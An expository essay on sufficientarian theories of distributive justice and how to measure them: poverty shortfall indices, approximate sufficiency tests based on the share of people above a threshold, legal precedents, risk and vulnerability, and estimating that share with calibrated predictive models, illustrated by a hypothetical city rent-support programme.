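The measures that most agencies use today grew out of work on hunger in Kenya. The development economist Erik Thorbecke had advised the Kenyan government on a plan to reduce malnutrition, and wanted a measure of food poverty that reflected how far households fell short. Foster, Greer and Thorbecke (2010) recall in *The Foster-Greer-Thorbecke Poverty Measures* that Thorbecke had doubts about Sen's ranks, under which a poor person's weight depends on how many other poor people are better off. Thorbecke's student Joel Greer instead weighted each shortfall by its own size, which means squaring it. James Foster, then a student of economic theory, helped turn this into a family of measures, which the three published in 1984.

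For each person below the threshold, take the shortfall as a fraction of the threshold and raise it to a power *a*. Everyone else gets zero. The measure is the average over the whole population of *n* people:

*P*ₐ = (1/*n*) × the sum, over people below *t*, of ((*t* − *u*)/*t*)ᵃ

If *a* is 0, each poor person contributes 1 and the measure is the share below the threshold. If *a* is 1, it is the average shortfall. If *a* is 2, it is the average squared shortfall, so that someone with twice the shortfall counts four times as much. As *a* grows very large, only the condition of the poorest person matters. (The 1984 paper counted people exactly at the threshold as poor, and the 2010 one does not. This affects only the case where *a* is 0, because these people have no shortfall.)

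Counting the people who reach a threshold and measuring how far others fall short can rank two groups in opposite orders. Take two groups of five people and a threshold of 10. In the first group, everyone is at 9. In the second, two people are at 1 and three are at 10. The second group does better by the count, because three people reach the threshold and no one in the first group does, but its total shortfall is 18, compared with 5 in the first.

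| | Five people at 9 | Two people at 1, three at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Share with enough | 0% | 60% |
| Share below the threshold (*a* = 0) | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Average shortfall (*a* = 1) | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| Average squared shortfall (*a* = 2) | 0.01 | 0.324 |

Everyone in the first group falls short by a tenth of the threshold, so the average shortfall is 0.1 and the average squared shortfall is 0.01. In the second group, two of the five people fall short by nine tenths, so the averages are 1.8/5 = 0.36 and 1.62/5 = 0.324. By the count, the second group is doing far better, but its average shortfall is 3.6 times as large and its average squared shortfall more than 32 times as large. The ranking by count reverses once *a* exceeds about 0.42, which gives the size of shortfalls only a little weight.

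If the good is food, it is hard to believe that the second group is better off. Its members also have 13 fewer units in total. Anyone who prefers the second group has to think that the last unit before the threshold is worth more than all the others, as it is with Frankfurt's medicine.

The two people at 9 and 4 bring out the difference between averaging shortfalls and squaring them:

| | People at 9 and 4 | People at 10 and 3 |
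|---|---|---|
| Share below the threshold | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Average shortfall | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Average squared shortfall | 0.185 | 0.245 |

When the poorer person gives up a unit, the share of people below the threshold falls, the average shortfall stays the same, and the average squared shortfall rises. Of these three measures, only the last meets Sen's second condition here. Sen's own index also fails the condition. It drops from about 0.43 to 0.35 under his formula for small numbers, because the recipient is no longer poor. Foster and colleagues limit the condition to transfers from a poor person to a richer poor person, and Sen's index satisfies that version as long as both stay poor.

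Another advantage probably did more to make the new measures popular. The figure for a whole population is the average of the figures for its parts, weighted by their size. If the two groups of five are districts of one city, the city's average squared shortfall is (0.01 + 0.324)/2 = 0.167, and 97 per cent of it comes from the second district. If the city shared out its budget by headcount, five sevenths would go to the first district, where everyone is one unit short. Sen's index can't be broken down this way, because each person's weight depends on everyone else who is poor. When Sudhir Anand used it to study poverty in Malaysia in the 1970s, he had to go back to the headcount to compare different parts of the population. The World Bank and many United Nations agencies now regularly report the Foster–Greer–Thorbecke measures.

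The headcount still has some advantages. Anyone can understand that 60 per cent of people have enough, whereas a squared shortfall of 0.324 means little except in comparison with another one. Measuring shortfalls also requires someone to choose *a*, and it requires a scale on which distances mean something. If the levels are answers to a survey question about health, we may be fairly sure who is in good health, which is all the headcount requires, without being able to say that one person's shortfall is nine times another's.

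Squaring shortfalls can also give badly wrong results when it is applied to the wrong good. In Frankfurt's example, giving all ten patients four units of medicine produces an average squared shortfall of 0.04, compared with 0.2 for saving eight of them, so the option in which everyone dies looks better. Measuring welfare instead of medicine again fixes the problem. If a patient who dies has a welfare level of zero however much medicine they received, the equal division scores 1, the worst possible, and saving eight still scores 0.2.

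### Rankings that compare shortfalls first

A poverty measure ignores everyone above the threshold, so it shows how much poverty there is but not which of two whole distributions is better. *Thresholds, critical levels, and generalized sufficientarian principles* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, 2021) proposes a family of rankings that compare whole distributions in two steps. The first step adds up the shortfalls of people below the threshold, with extra weight on low levels, and ranks the distribution with the smaller total higher. If the totals are equal, the second step compares the people at or above the threshold, so gains to them can never outweigh a loss below it.

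Suppose each person's level is valued at its square root and the threshold is 10. Someone at 9 has a loss of √10 − √9, or about 0.16, and someone at 1 has a loss of about 2.16. The total loss is about 0.81 for the five people at 9 and 4.32 for the two at 1, so the outcome with five people at 9 is better.

The family also allows a fixed extra loss for each person below the threshold, much like the penalty *b* in Cato and Chung's lifeboat cases. In this example, an extra loss above about 1.17 makes the second group better, because the loss applies to only two of its members. As the extra loss grows, the ranking approaches Frankfurt's count. Bossert and colleagues regard the count as a limiting case of their family and find several faults in it. Under the count, some gains that leave nobody worse off are not improvements, and the best distribution can be very unequal when there is not enough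 for everyone. If they also require the ranking to respect transfers across the threshold, the count is no longer a limit of the narrower family that remains.

These rankings answer both complaints about the headcount rule. Someone at 1 can matter more than someone at 9, and a gain for anybody is an improvement if nobody loses. But the rankings keep lexical priority, so a one-unit gain for Knight's person at 99 still outweighs any number of losses above 100.

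The total shortfall and the average shortfall can also move in opposite directions when the population changes. Suppose the threshold is 10 and a town consists of two people at 1. If someone at 9 moves in, the average shortfall falls from 0.9 of the threshold to about 0.63, although nobody in the town is better off. The total rises from 18 units to 19. Neither figure is a good guide to whether the town's policies have improved.

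Bossert and colleagues use a critical level, the level of well-being at which adding a person leaves things exactly as good as before. They prove that it cannot be below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10 and the critical level is 8. Adding a person at 9 would then be an improvement for the group below the threshold. Because that group has absolute priority, it would be better for the new person to be at 9 than at 12, which would put them outside the group. This is absurd, since the person is better off at 12.

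A shortfall is harder to define when there are several goods. Basili and colleagues define a sufficiency gap as the number of steps between what a person has and the nearest combination that counts as enough, or zero if the person already has enough. If enough means 10 units of health and 10 of schooling, a person with 6 of health and 10 of schooling has a gap of 4. But their definition counts steps in both directions, so someone with 6 of health and 15 of schooling has a gap of 9, and the extra schooling makes that person look worse off. Counting only the missing units would correct this.

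They then describe several ways to rank distributions by their gaps. One uses the average gap. Another, called leximax, compares the largest gaps first, then the next largest if those are equal, and so on. If the threshold is 10 units of a single good, three people might have 5 each, or one might have 4 and the other two 9 each. Nobody has enough in either case, so the two distributions are equal under the headcount rule. The gaps are 5, 5 and 5 in the first and 6, 1 and 1 in the second. The second ranks higher by the average because its average gap is much smaller, while the first ranks higher under leximax because its largest gap is 5 rather than 6.

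Another ranking uses the median gap among people below the threshold. This figure can rise even when one person gains and nobody loses. If three people have gaps of 1, 5 and 9, the median is 5. When the person with the gap of 1 reaches the threshold, only the gaps of 5 and 9 remain. The rule takes the larger of the two, so the figure rises to 9.

Choosing between the average and leximax means choosing between helping many people a little and helping the worst off first, and the threshold does not settle that choice. Basili and colleagues think it does not have to, because a ministry can use the yes-or-no grades to judge whether everyone has enough, and then decide whom to help first on utilitarian, egalitarian or prioritarian grounds.

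## The share above the threshold as an approximate test of justice

Hardly any real programme brings everyone up to the threshold, so Hertweck and colleagues propose testing how close a programme comes. Their test for sufficientarianism has three steps. These are easiest to follow in the rent-support programme, which has 1,000 applicants, 300 grants and a threshold of 10 units left after rent.

### From a criterion to an approximate criterion

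The first step states the ideal as a criterion:

*u* ≥ *t* for every person

One applicant at 9 makes this false, and a large programme will almost certainly have one. If each of 1,000 applicants independently has a 99 per cent chance of ending the year with enough, the chance that all of them do is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000.

The second step uses the share of people with enough as the metric:

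share above the threshold = number of people with *u* ≥ *t* ÷ number of people assessed

The third step turns the metric back into a yes-or-no test by asking whether the share is high enough:

share above the threshold ≥ *q*

The approximate criterion requires at least a share *q* of people to be above the threshold. If the city sets *q* at 95 per cent, a scoring rule passes if it leaves 50 applicants short and fails if it leaves 400 short. Hertweck and colleagues use 95 per cent in an example but do not recommend any figure. They also want a separate check on whether some social groups suffer more of the shortfalls than others.

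They call the share an intuitive metric and give no other argument for it, though they note that a criterion can always be turned into a metric in several ways, each with a different emphasis. The criterion doesn't determine which metric to use. The share reaches 100 per cent exactly when the total shortfall is zero, which is also exactly when the lowest level is at least 10. All three metrics therefore share the same ideal, but they can rank imperfect distributions differently.

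### Testing without knowing the alternatives

Suppose the worst-off applicant ends the year with 4 units. A sufficientarian can tell from this that the city has missed its goal, because 4 is below the threshold of 10. A follower of maximin also needs to know what the alternatives were. If no other use of the grants would have left the worst-off person with more than 4, the city has done exactly what maximin requires.

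For this reason, Hertweck and colleagues call sufficientarianism and egalitarianism criterion-type theories, and maximin an optimization-type theory. In the rent programme, comparing all the feasible distributions would be very hard. There are more than 10²⁶³ ways to give 300 grants to 1,000 people, and the city sees the result of only one. To work out the others, it would need to know how each applicant would have fared both with and without a grant, but it observes only one of the two.

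For maximin, they therefore propose a metric, the average level of the worst-off 5 per cent, but no criterion. They prefer this average to the level of the single worst-off person, who may be an outlier. In the rent programme, it would be the average level of the lowest 50 applicants. An average of 6 might be excellent in a year of steep rent rises but poor in an ordinary one. The share above the threshold is easier to interpret because it has a fixed maximum of 100 per cent.

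Being able to ignore the alternatives has a price, though. The share describes how people are doing, whatever the cause, so it can be a bad guide to how much a programme has done for them. Imagine two cities that each give out 300 grants and require a share of 95 per cent:

| | Would have had enough without the programme | Have enough with it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer city | 650 of 1,000 | 900 of 1,000 | Fails |
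| Richer city | 955 of 1,000 | 960 of 1,000 | Passes |

The programme in the poorer city brought 250 people up to the threshold, and the one in the richer city brought 5. The test gives sensible answers about how close each city's distribution is to just, but it ranks the two programmes in the wrong order. To compare the programmes, a city has to estimate what would have happened without them, which the test was supposed to make unnecessary.

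### Where the required share comes from

Sufficientarians argue at length about the threshold *t*, but their theory gives no value below 100 per cent for *q*, the share of people who must be above it, because it requires everyone to have enough. The arguments for a particular *t* don't help to set *q* either. The amount of food that keeps a person well nourished may settle the threshold for food, but it leaves open how many people in a thousand may go hungry before a distribution stops being approximately just.

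In a preprint of their paper, Hertweck and colleagues suggest that theorists of justice neglect such questions because they see putting a theory into practice as a technical matter. But choosing *q* is also a moral matter. A city that chooses 95 per cent has decided that an outcome can be approximately just even if 50 of 1,000 applicants fall below the threshold.

A federal court in New York faced the same gap in *Woodruff v. Lavine* (1976). The plaintiffs complained that a screening programme for children had enrolled only 10 to 14 per cent of those eligible. Their experts thought it had to screen 80 to 85 per cent to count as a success. The court agreed that this was a desirable goal but refused to judge the programme by it, because neither the statute nor the regulations set a percentage.

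The best-known required share in public policy is probably the World Bank's. In 2013 the Bank adopted the goal of ending extreme poverty by 2030, which it defined as reducing it to no more than 3 per cent of the world's population. In the terms used here, *q* was 97 per cent. The Bank defended this figure in *A Measured Approach to Ending Poverty and Boosting Shared Prosperity* (2015), arguing that poverty in some countries was too deep and widespread to eliminate by 2030, and that some people fall into poverty for a time for reasons beyond their control. It also cited simple simulations in which the world could reach 3 per cent if consumption per person grew by 4 per cent a year in every developing country and inequality stayed the same. The Bank called such uniform growth highly implausible.

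The United Nations chose zero for the same year. In *SDG1*, the economist Martin Ravallion (2020) argues that the difference matters because the last 3 per cent are the hardest to reach. His summary of the paper for the Center for Global Development, *Three Percent is a Big Difference*, gives the example of Malaysia, where the poverty rate at $1.90 a day was down to 3 per cent in 1984 but was still 0.1 per cent 32 years later.

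Feasibility is a good reason not to blame an agency for failing to do the impossible. But if *q* is whatever share the city can achieve with its budget, the council can lower the standard by cutting the budget, which is odd. Suppose the best achievable share is 95 per cent with 300 grants and 85 per cent with 150. The council could halve the budget and the programme would still pass, with 100 more people below the threshold. The city could avoid this by judging the programme's director against what her budget allows and the council against a fixed share, but it would then need a reason other than feasibility for the fixed share.

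The World Bank expects some "frictional" poverty to persist as people fall below the line and climb out again, which supports a different kind of tolerance. Suppose 50 of the same 1,000 people are below the threshold each year. If it is a different 50 every time, each person will have had one bad year after twenty years. If it is always the same 50, they will have had twenty bad years and everyone else none. The share is 95 per cent every year in both cases, but only the first is frictional. A city that defends its *q* this way should check whether the same people are below the threshold each year.

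Cost is a more direct justification. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) estimates the cost of reducing the poverty rate to 1 per cent, a *q* of 99 per cent, in 34 countries that contain about three quarters of the world's extremely poor people. With transfers based on things officials can observe, such as housing materials, this would cost $211 billion a year. That is four times what the same reduction in total shortfall would cost if officials knew every household's standard of living. A basic income for everyone, set at the poverty line, would leave nobody below it but would cost more than five times as much as the targeted transfers. A government that accepts a poverty rate of 1 per cent saves most of that difference.

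Whether the saving justifies the shortfalls depends on what else the money would do. If it would bring more people up to the threshold in another way, such as through clinics, any sufficientarian can accept a *q* below 100 per cent. If it would only lower taxes for people who already have plenty, a sufficientarian who gives lexical priority to people below the threshold cannot accept the shortfalls, however large the saving. A sufficientarian who gives those people only extra weight can accept the shortfalls, but has to show that the saving is large enough.

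A city might also allow for errors in its records. If its survey wrongly records 2 per cent of people who have enough as falling short, a population in which everyone has enough will have a recorded share of about 98 per cent. Failing that population would be unreasonable. But this justifies a *q* of 98 per cent only while the survey is that inaccurate, and *q* should rise when the survey improves.

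None of these arguments leads to 95 per cent in particular. A city that picks it because it is a familiar round number should at least say how many shortfalls it is accepting and why it could not prevent them.

### Who counts

The share also depends on the denominator. Suppose 30 of the 300 people who received grants end the year without enough, as do 20 of the 700 applicants who received none. Another 500 tenants faced eviction but never applied, and 200 of them do not have enough. All other tenants in the city have enough.

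| People assessed | Number | Number with enough | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant recipients | 300 | 270 | 90% |
| Applicants | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |
| Tenants facing eviction | 1,500 | 1,250 | 83.3% |
| All renters | 40,000 | 39,750 | 99.4% |

With *q* at 95 per cent, the city passes if it assesses applicants or all renters, and fails if it assesses recipients or tenants facing eviction. Tenants facing eviction seem the best choice, since the programme exists for them and a tenant who never heard of it may need it most. Including all renters mostly adds people who were never at risk.

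The same problem affects global figures. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* notes that individual countries would need to get down only to 1.6 per cent for the world to reach a poverty rate of 1 per cent, because some countries already have almost no extreme poverty. Ravallion points out that surveys also probably undercount refugees, undocumented migrants and stateless people. If a poor person moves to a country whose survey misses them, measured poverty falls even if they stay poor.

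Hertweck and colleagues also require that the people compared be "equally deserving". They let desert stand for any justification of unequal treatment, including more urgent need. The condition is easy to understand for an egalitarian, since someone who works twice as many hours may deserve more pay. Its meaning is less clear for a sufficientarian, who wants everyone to have enough, and the city could apply it in at least two ways.

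The agency could leave out applicants who do not deserve help. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 applicants have enough, so the programme fails a test that requires 95 per cent. Staff then exclude 80 people whom they blame for their own arrears, 60 of whom do not have enough. Of the remaining 920, 880 have enough, which is 95.7 per cent, so the programme passes even though nobody is better off. Anyone who thinks people who ruin their own lives are still owed enough will reject this use of desert, and even someone who accepts it should worry about letting the agency decide whom to blame.

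The city could instead adjust the threshold to each person's needs. If 30 of the 950 applicants with at least 10 units are disabled people who have 11 but need 13, only 920 have enough, and a programme that passed under the uniform threshold now fails. Adjusting the threshold fits Frankfurt's view that how much is enough depends on a person's own life, but someone has to assess every applicant's needs, which makes the test less simple.

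### A test of one percentile

If the 1,000 applicants are ranked from the lowest level to the highest, at least 95 per cent of them have enough exactly when the 51st person has at least 10, because then no more than 50 are below 10. With *q* at 95 per cent, the test therefore depends only on the level of the person at about the fifth percentile. With *q* at 50 per cent, it would depend on someone in the middle of the ranking, and with *q* at 100 per cent, on the worst-off person.

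This has strange results when the people at the front of the line are very badly off:

| | J | K | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest levels | 50 people at 9 | 50 people at 0 | 51 people at 9.9 |
| Everyone else | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Level of the 51st person | 12 | 12 | 9.9 |
| Share with enough | 95% | 95% | 94.9% |
| Result at *q* = 95% | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Average of the lowest 50 | 9 | 0 | 9.9 |

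J and K have the same share of people above the threshold, although 50 people in K have nothing. L fails because one person too many is a tenth of a unit below the threshold, yet it is hard to think of a sufficientarian reason to prefer K to L. The bottom row shows the metric that Hertweck and colleagues propose for maximin. It concerns the same 5 per cent of people whom the sufficiency test allows to be below the threshold, and it ranks the three distributions as most people would.

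Something like this has happened to the world's poorest people. Ravallion estimates that they live on about $1.00 a day, roughly what the poorest had 30 years earlier, although a much smaller share of people now live below $1.90. Progress in reducing the share below the poverty line has since stalled. According to the World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026), one person in ten lives below the present line of $3.00 a day, the same as in 2019.

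A city can reduce the problem by reporting a second figure, such as the average of the lowest 50 or one of the shortfall measures that economists use. It could also apply the test twice, requiring 95 per cent of applicants to have at least 10 and 99.5 per cent to have at least 5. K would then fail. But each extra threshold needs its own required share and its own justification.

### A claim that belongs to each person

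The most serious objection to the test is that it adds people together. Many sufficientarians think that each person has a claim to enough. If Rosa has 3 units, the fact that 950 other applicants have at least 10 does nothing to meet her claim. Suppose the city passes this year with 50 people short, including Rosa. If Sam had also fallen short, the city would have failed, but Rosa's life and her claim would have been the same.

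Fairness metrics for automated decisions often have a similar weakness. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, use the philosopher Joel Feinberg's distinction between comparative injustice, which depends on how others fare, and non-comparative injustice, which does not. They imagine a judge who denies parole to every defendant without considering the facts of any case. He treats everyone equally, so a metric that compares groups would show no disparity, but he has wronged each defendant who had a good case. The share above the threshold is better than such metrics in one respect, because it would be zero if everyone fell short, but other people's good outcomes can still make up for Rosa's bad one.

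A defender can reply that the test is for ranking and monitoring systems, not for justifying anyone's shortfall. Hertweck and colleagues themselves urge practitioners not to treat a passed statistical test as proof of justice. Basili and colleagues give a distribution a 1 if everyone has enough and a 0 otherwise, and report the share who have enough as a separate rating. By their method, the rent programme gets a 0 and 95 per cent, so it is unjust but closer to just than a programme that gets a 0 and 60 per cent. They treat a missed benchmark as a sign that someone should consider a remedy.

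American law has an example of a required share used this way. In *Blessing v. Freestone* (1997), five mothers in Arizona sued over the state's failure to collect child support for them. Federal law required each state's programme to be in "substantial compliance", which a state could achieve by providing most of the required services in 75 per cent of the cases that auditors reviewed. A state could therefore pass even if a mother's case was among the other 25 per cent. The Supreme Court held that the requirement measured the performance of the whole system and gave individuals no rights.

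The case supports the defender's description of what such tests are for, but it also shows the danger that a test can permit failures in practice, even if it officially permits none, when people who fall short have no other way to complain. The Court left open whether more specific parts of the law gave the mothers rights. If none did, the yardstick would be the only standard anyone enforced, and a state that passed would have no legal reason to help them.

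The Constitutional Court of South Africa took a middle course in 2000. Irene Grootboom and her neighbours had left Wallacedene, a squatter settlement on the edge of Cape Town, and officials had evicted them from the land they moved to. The city had been short of more than 100,000 homes in 1994, and the government was building on a large scale. The Court did not give every homeless person a right to a house on demand, but it held that the housing programme was inadequate because it did not provide for people in desperate need. Even a statistically successful programme, it said, could fail for this reason. On that view, K would be unacceptable even if *q* were set so that K passed.

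The defender's reply works better for the metric than for the approximate criterion. A city needs only the share to rank two scoring rules or to see whether this year went better than last. The criterion adds a required share at which the city declares the result good enough, and Rosa can object to that declaration. The required share is easier to defend as a trigger for review. If the share is below 95 per cent, the city has to review its scoring rule and its budget. At or above 95 per cent, it can keep the rule, but Rosa and the 49 others can still ask for help, and the city still has to explain why it cannot help them.

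To help them, the city also has to know why they fell short. Fazelpour and Lipton object that measuring the distance from an ideal does not show what caused the gap or who should close it. In the rent programme, 30 of the 50 received grants, so for them the grant was probably too small or came too late. The other 20 received nothing because the model scored their risk too low. Larger grants could therefore help only the 30, who would gain nothing from a better model. If each of the 30 is 2 units short, 60 units would bring them all to the threshold, and the council has as much reason to look for that money when the share above the threshold is 95 per cent as it would if the share were 94.

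## Testing for sufficiency when outcomes are uncertain

The city has to hand out the grants at the start of the year, but it can't count how many applicants had enough until the year is over. At the start, it can know only how likely each applicant is to end up at each level. To use the threshold to decide who gets a grant, it has to settle what counts as having enough when a person's level is still uncertain.

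### Rosa, Sam and Tom before the year begins

Suppose the threshold is 10 units left after rent. Rosa lives on a fixed pension and will certainly have 9. Sam sells on commission and has an even chance of having 20 or 0. Tom has a modest job that leaves him with 10, but he has a 10 per cent chance of losing it and having 0.

A person's expected utility is the probability-weighted average of their possible utility levels. Their expected shortfall is the average of their possible shortfalls, weighted the same way. The city could say that a person has enough if their expected utility is at least 10, if their chance of reaching 10 is high enough, or if their expected shortfall is small enough.

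| | Rosa | Sam | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible levels | 9 for certain | 20 or 0, equally likely | 10 (90%) or 0 (10%) |
| Expected utility | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Chance of having enough | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| Expected shortfall | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Sam ranks first by expected utility, second by the chance of having enough, and last by expected shortfall. Rosa ranks last by the chance of having enough but ties with Tom for first by expected shortfall.

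Judging people by their expected utility is an *ex ante* approach, which applies the threshold to a person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. The other two measures are *ex post*, which means they apply the threshold to each possible outcome and then take an average. The *ex ante* approach has a serious drawback here, because if the city had 1,000 applicants like Sam, all of them would count as having enough in January, though about 500 would have nothing in December.

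Development economists have a similar disagreement about how to measure a household's vulnerability to poverty. Calvo (2016), in *Vulnerability to poverty*, describes measures based on low expected utility, the probability of being poor, and expected poverty more generally. Calvo and Dercon (2007), in *Vulnerability to Poverty*, imagine a farmer who will be poor if there is a drought but not if it rains. They argue that a better harvest in rainy years would not make her less vulnerable, because a drought would be just as likely and just as bad. They assume that her standard of living in each case already includes any help from savings and insurance, so the extra grain cannot feed her in a drought. On that assumption, a sufficientarian has good reason to agree with them and reject expected utility as the test.

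Like the headcount rule, the chance of having enough ignores how far people fall short. Swapping Rosa's pension for Sam's commission would therefore raise her chance from 0 to 50 per cent, even though she might then have nothing. To use this measure, the city must also choose how high a chance is high enough. Tom counts as having enough if the city requires 90 per cent, but nobody does if it requires 95.

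Calvo and Dercon propose a measure that takes account of both the size of a shortfall and the risk:

vulnerability = 1 − the expected value of (min(*u*, *t*)/*t*)ᵃ, with *a* between 0 and 1

With *a* at one half, Rosa's vulnerability is about 0.05, Tom's is 0.1 and Sam's is 0.5. As *a* approaches 1, the measure approaches the expected shortfall as a fraction of the threshold, and Rosa and Tom tie again. Lower values of *a* rank Rosa as less vulnerable than Tom because her shortfall is small and certain, while his is unlikely but total. This ranking is sensible for income, but not for a good like Frankfurt's medicine, where Tom would clearly have better prospects than Rosa.

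### Averaging over realised shortfalls

Adler and colleagues extend the shortfall-first rankings of Bossert and colleagues to choices under risk. They list the possible states of the world, such as a recession or a normal year, and give each state *s* a probability πₛ. They then calculate the loss in each state and take the average:

expected loss = the sum, over all states *s*, of πₛ × the sum, over people below *t* in that state, of (*g*(*t*) − *g*(*u*))

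Here *g* is a continuous function that rises with *u* and determines how much each level counts. A prospect with a smaller expected loss is better. If the expected losses are equal, the prospect with the larger expected gains above the threshold is better. When *g*(*u*) is simply *u*, the expected loss is the expected total shortfall. When *g* is the square root, the losses are about 0.16 for Rosa, 0.32 for Tom and 1.58 for Sam.

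Adler and colleagues call this *ex post* sufficientarianism. If they compared each person's expected utility with the threshold instead, a terrible outcome would stop mattering once it was unlikely enough. With a threshold of 10, someone with a 99 per cent chance of 11 and a 1 per cent chance of 0 would have no shortfall, because their expected utility is 10.89. Under Adler and colleagues' formula, with *g*(*u*) equal to *u*, the same person has an expected loss of 0.1.

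They also write that any possible shortfall is a significant problem on their approach, whatever its probability. This is true only when the alternative is a benefit above the threshold. No such benefit, however large, can make up for even a one-in-a-million increase in the chance that someone falls short. When the choice is between one possible shortfall and another, probability matters in the usual way, and a 1 per cent chance of 0 is no worse than a guaranteed level of 9.9.

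### What the priority for shortfalls costs

Giving shortfalls lexical priority violates continuity, whether or not there is risk. It also conflicts with the social expected utility hypothesis, the principle that one can assign a number to each final distribution and rank prospects by the expected value of that number. Much policy analysis works this way.

Suppose such a number exists, and call it *W*. Let Rosa have any level from 9 to 10, while the others all have 11 or all have 12. For each of Rosa's levels, *W* is higher when the others have 12, so the two values of *W* mark out a stretch of the number line. The slightest gain for Rosa matters more than any gain for the others, so the stretch for a higher level lies entirely above the stretch for a lower one, and no two stretches overlap. Each stretch contains at least one fraction, but there are more levels between 9 and 10 than there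 are fractions, so *W* cannot exist.

Adler and colleagues keep the hypothesis for comparisons in which either nobody is above the threshold or nobody is below it. An agency that must also compare outcomes across the threshold cannot use a single welfare figure.

*Ex post* sufficientarianism also violates the principle that a prospect is better if it gives everyone a higher expected utility. Suppose the city can give everyone 10 for certain, or adopt a scheme under which everyone gets 20 with a probability of 90 per cent and 9 otherwise. Expected utility under the scheme is 18.9 for each person. But only the scheme could leave people below the threshold, so *ex post* sufficientarianism ranks 10 for certain higher, and would do so even if the chance of getting 9 were one in a million.

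This seems the hardest of the three drawbacks to accept, because the city would be denying everyone a much better prospect to protect those same people from a slight risk. Prioritarians who average over outcomes also violate the principle, since they might refuse to replace everyone's certain 9 with Sam's gamble. But with ordinary weights they would accept the scheme, because they can weigh a small chance of 9 against a large chance of 20.

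Adler and colleagues also describe a version that ignores utility above the threshold. It ranks prospects by expected loss alone, and prospects with equal expected loss rank equally. This version is continuous, and it satisfies the social expected utility hypothesis because *W* can be the negative of the total loss in each state. It still ranks 10 for certain above the scheme.

The headcount rule also has an *ex post* form, which ranks prospects by the expected number of people with enough.

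| Ranking | Continuous | Satisfies the social expected utility hypothesis | Counts every gain when there is no risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss, then gains above the threshold | No | No | Yes |
| Expected loss only | Yes | Yes | Only below the threshold |
| Expected number with enough | No | Yes | No |

A sufficientarian who is willing to ignore gains above the threshold has little reason to count the people above it instead of adding up losses, unless anything less than the threshold amount is useless.

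### When many people fall short together

All three rankings depend only on each person's own chances, not on whether people fall short at the same time. Adler and colleagues see this as a way of respecting individuals. If two states are equally likely, swapping Sam's levels between them leaves his prospects and everyone else's unchanged.

Calvo and Dercon disagree, using an example with three people, a poverty line of 10 and three equally likely states. Everyone faces the same individual risks in both versions:

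| | Drought | Normal year | Floods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels in version 1 | 15, 7, 18 | 25, 12, 8 | 5, 20, 14 |
| Share with enough | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Levels in version 2 | 5, 7, 8 | 15, 12, 14 | 25, 20, 18 |
| Share with enough | 0 | 1 | 1 |

They think society may be more vulnerable in version 2, where a drought would make everyone poor at once. A government has good reason to worry about this, because neighbours who are all hungry cannot help each other.

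The timing also determines whether a programme meets its required share, even though the expected share is two thirds in both versions. If the required share *q* is 60 per cent, version 1 always passes and version 2 has a one-in-three chance of failing. If *q* is 95 per cent, version 1 always fails and version 2 probably passes.

Suppose each of the city's 1,000 applicants has a 95 per cent chance of having enough, independently of the others. The expected share is 95 per cent, but the chance that the actual share will be at least that high is only a little better than even. Raising each applicant's chance to 96 per cent would make the programme about 95 per cent likely to reach that share. These figures assume independence, which would fail if a recession could push hundreds of applicants below the threshold together.

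A programme that was certain to leave the same 50 people below the threshold would also have an expected share of 95 per cent, and it would always pass the test. Someone who wanted Frankfurt's ten patients to draw lots would prefer a programme that gave every applicant the same chance, even though that programme is much more likely to fail.

### Shares computed from predictions

To estimate the share in advance, the city can use a model that predicts each applicant's probability of having enough. If having enough counts as 1 and falling short counts as 0, the expected value for each person is that probability. The expected number of people with enough is therefore the sum of the probabilities, even if people tend to fall short together.

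Suppose the model gives 600 applicants a 95 per cent chance of having enough, 300 an 80 per cent chance and 100 a 30 per cent chance. The expected number with enough is 570 + 240 + 30 = 840, so the expected share is 84 per cent.

The accuracy of this figure depends on the accuracy of the probabilities. A model is calibrated if, among the people it gives an 80 per cent chance of having enough, 80 per cent end up with enough, and the same holds for every other prediction. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, proves that the average of perfectly calibrated probabilities equals the true share. The proof groups people by their predicted chance. In each group, the prediction times the number of people equals the number who have enough, so adding up the groups gives the total number with enough.

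The predicted share can be right without calibration if errors in different groups cancel out, but a city should not count on this. If only 90 per cent of the 600 most secure applicants end up with enough, and the other predictions are correct, the true share is 81 per cent.

A calibrated model can still be useless for deciding whom to help. If it gave all 1,000 applicants an 84 per cent chance, it would be calibrated and would give the right share, but the city would learn nothing about who needed a grant.

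A model calibrated for last year's applicants may not be calibrated for this year's. According to Moreo, averaging calibrated probabilities still works if the mix of applicants changes but people with the same characteristics fare as they did before. Averaging can fail if rents jump and people with the same income and arrears now fare worse. The model also has to predict how applicants will fare under the planned grants, and records of people who received no grant are not enough for that.

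It may seem simpler to count everyone whose chance is above 50 per cent as having enough. In the example this gives 900 people instead of 840. As *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) points out, this method treats every chance above the cutoff as a certainty and every chance below it as zero. If the city knows how often the method goes wrong, it can correct the result:

corrected share = (counted share − false positive rate) ÷ (true positive rate − false positive rate)

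Here the method correctly counts 810 of the 840 people who will have enough (96.4 per cent) and wrongly counts 90 of the 160 who will not (56.3 per cent). Correcting for these errors gives a share of 84 per cent. But the city has to estimate the error rates from past applicants and assume they still hold.

A model might instead predict each person's average level, and the city might count everyone whose prediction is at least 10. This applies the threshold to expected utility, so it can be wrong in either direction. For 1,000 people like Sam, the result would be 100 per cent when the expected share is 50. For 1,000 people like Tom, it would be zero when the expected share is 90 per cent. (Comparing a group's expected utility with the threshold hides even more, because it also averages over different people.)

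The error can also arise with less unusual prospects. Suppose every applicant has a predicted average of 12 and a 10 per cent chance of ending below 10. If the city counts everyone whose predicted average is at least 10, the share is 100 per cent, well above the required 95. But the expected share is 90 per cent, and about 100 people will not have enough. To avoid this, the city should train its model to predict whether each person will reach 10, or to predict the whole range of levels the person might have.

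Once the year is over, the city can check the share without a model by following up a random sample of applicants. If it contacted 400 of the 1,000 and all replied, its estimate would usually be within 3 percentage points of the true share.

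## Comparing groups by their shares above the threshold

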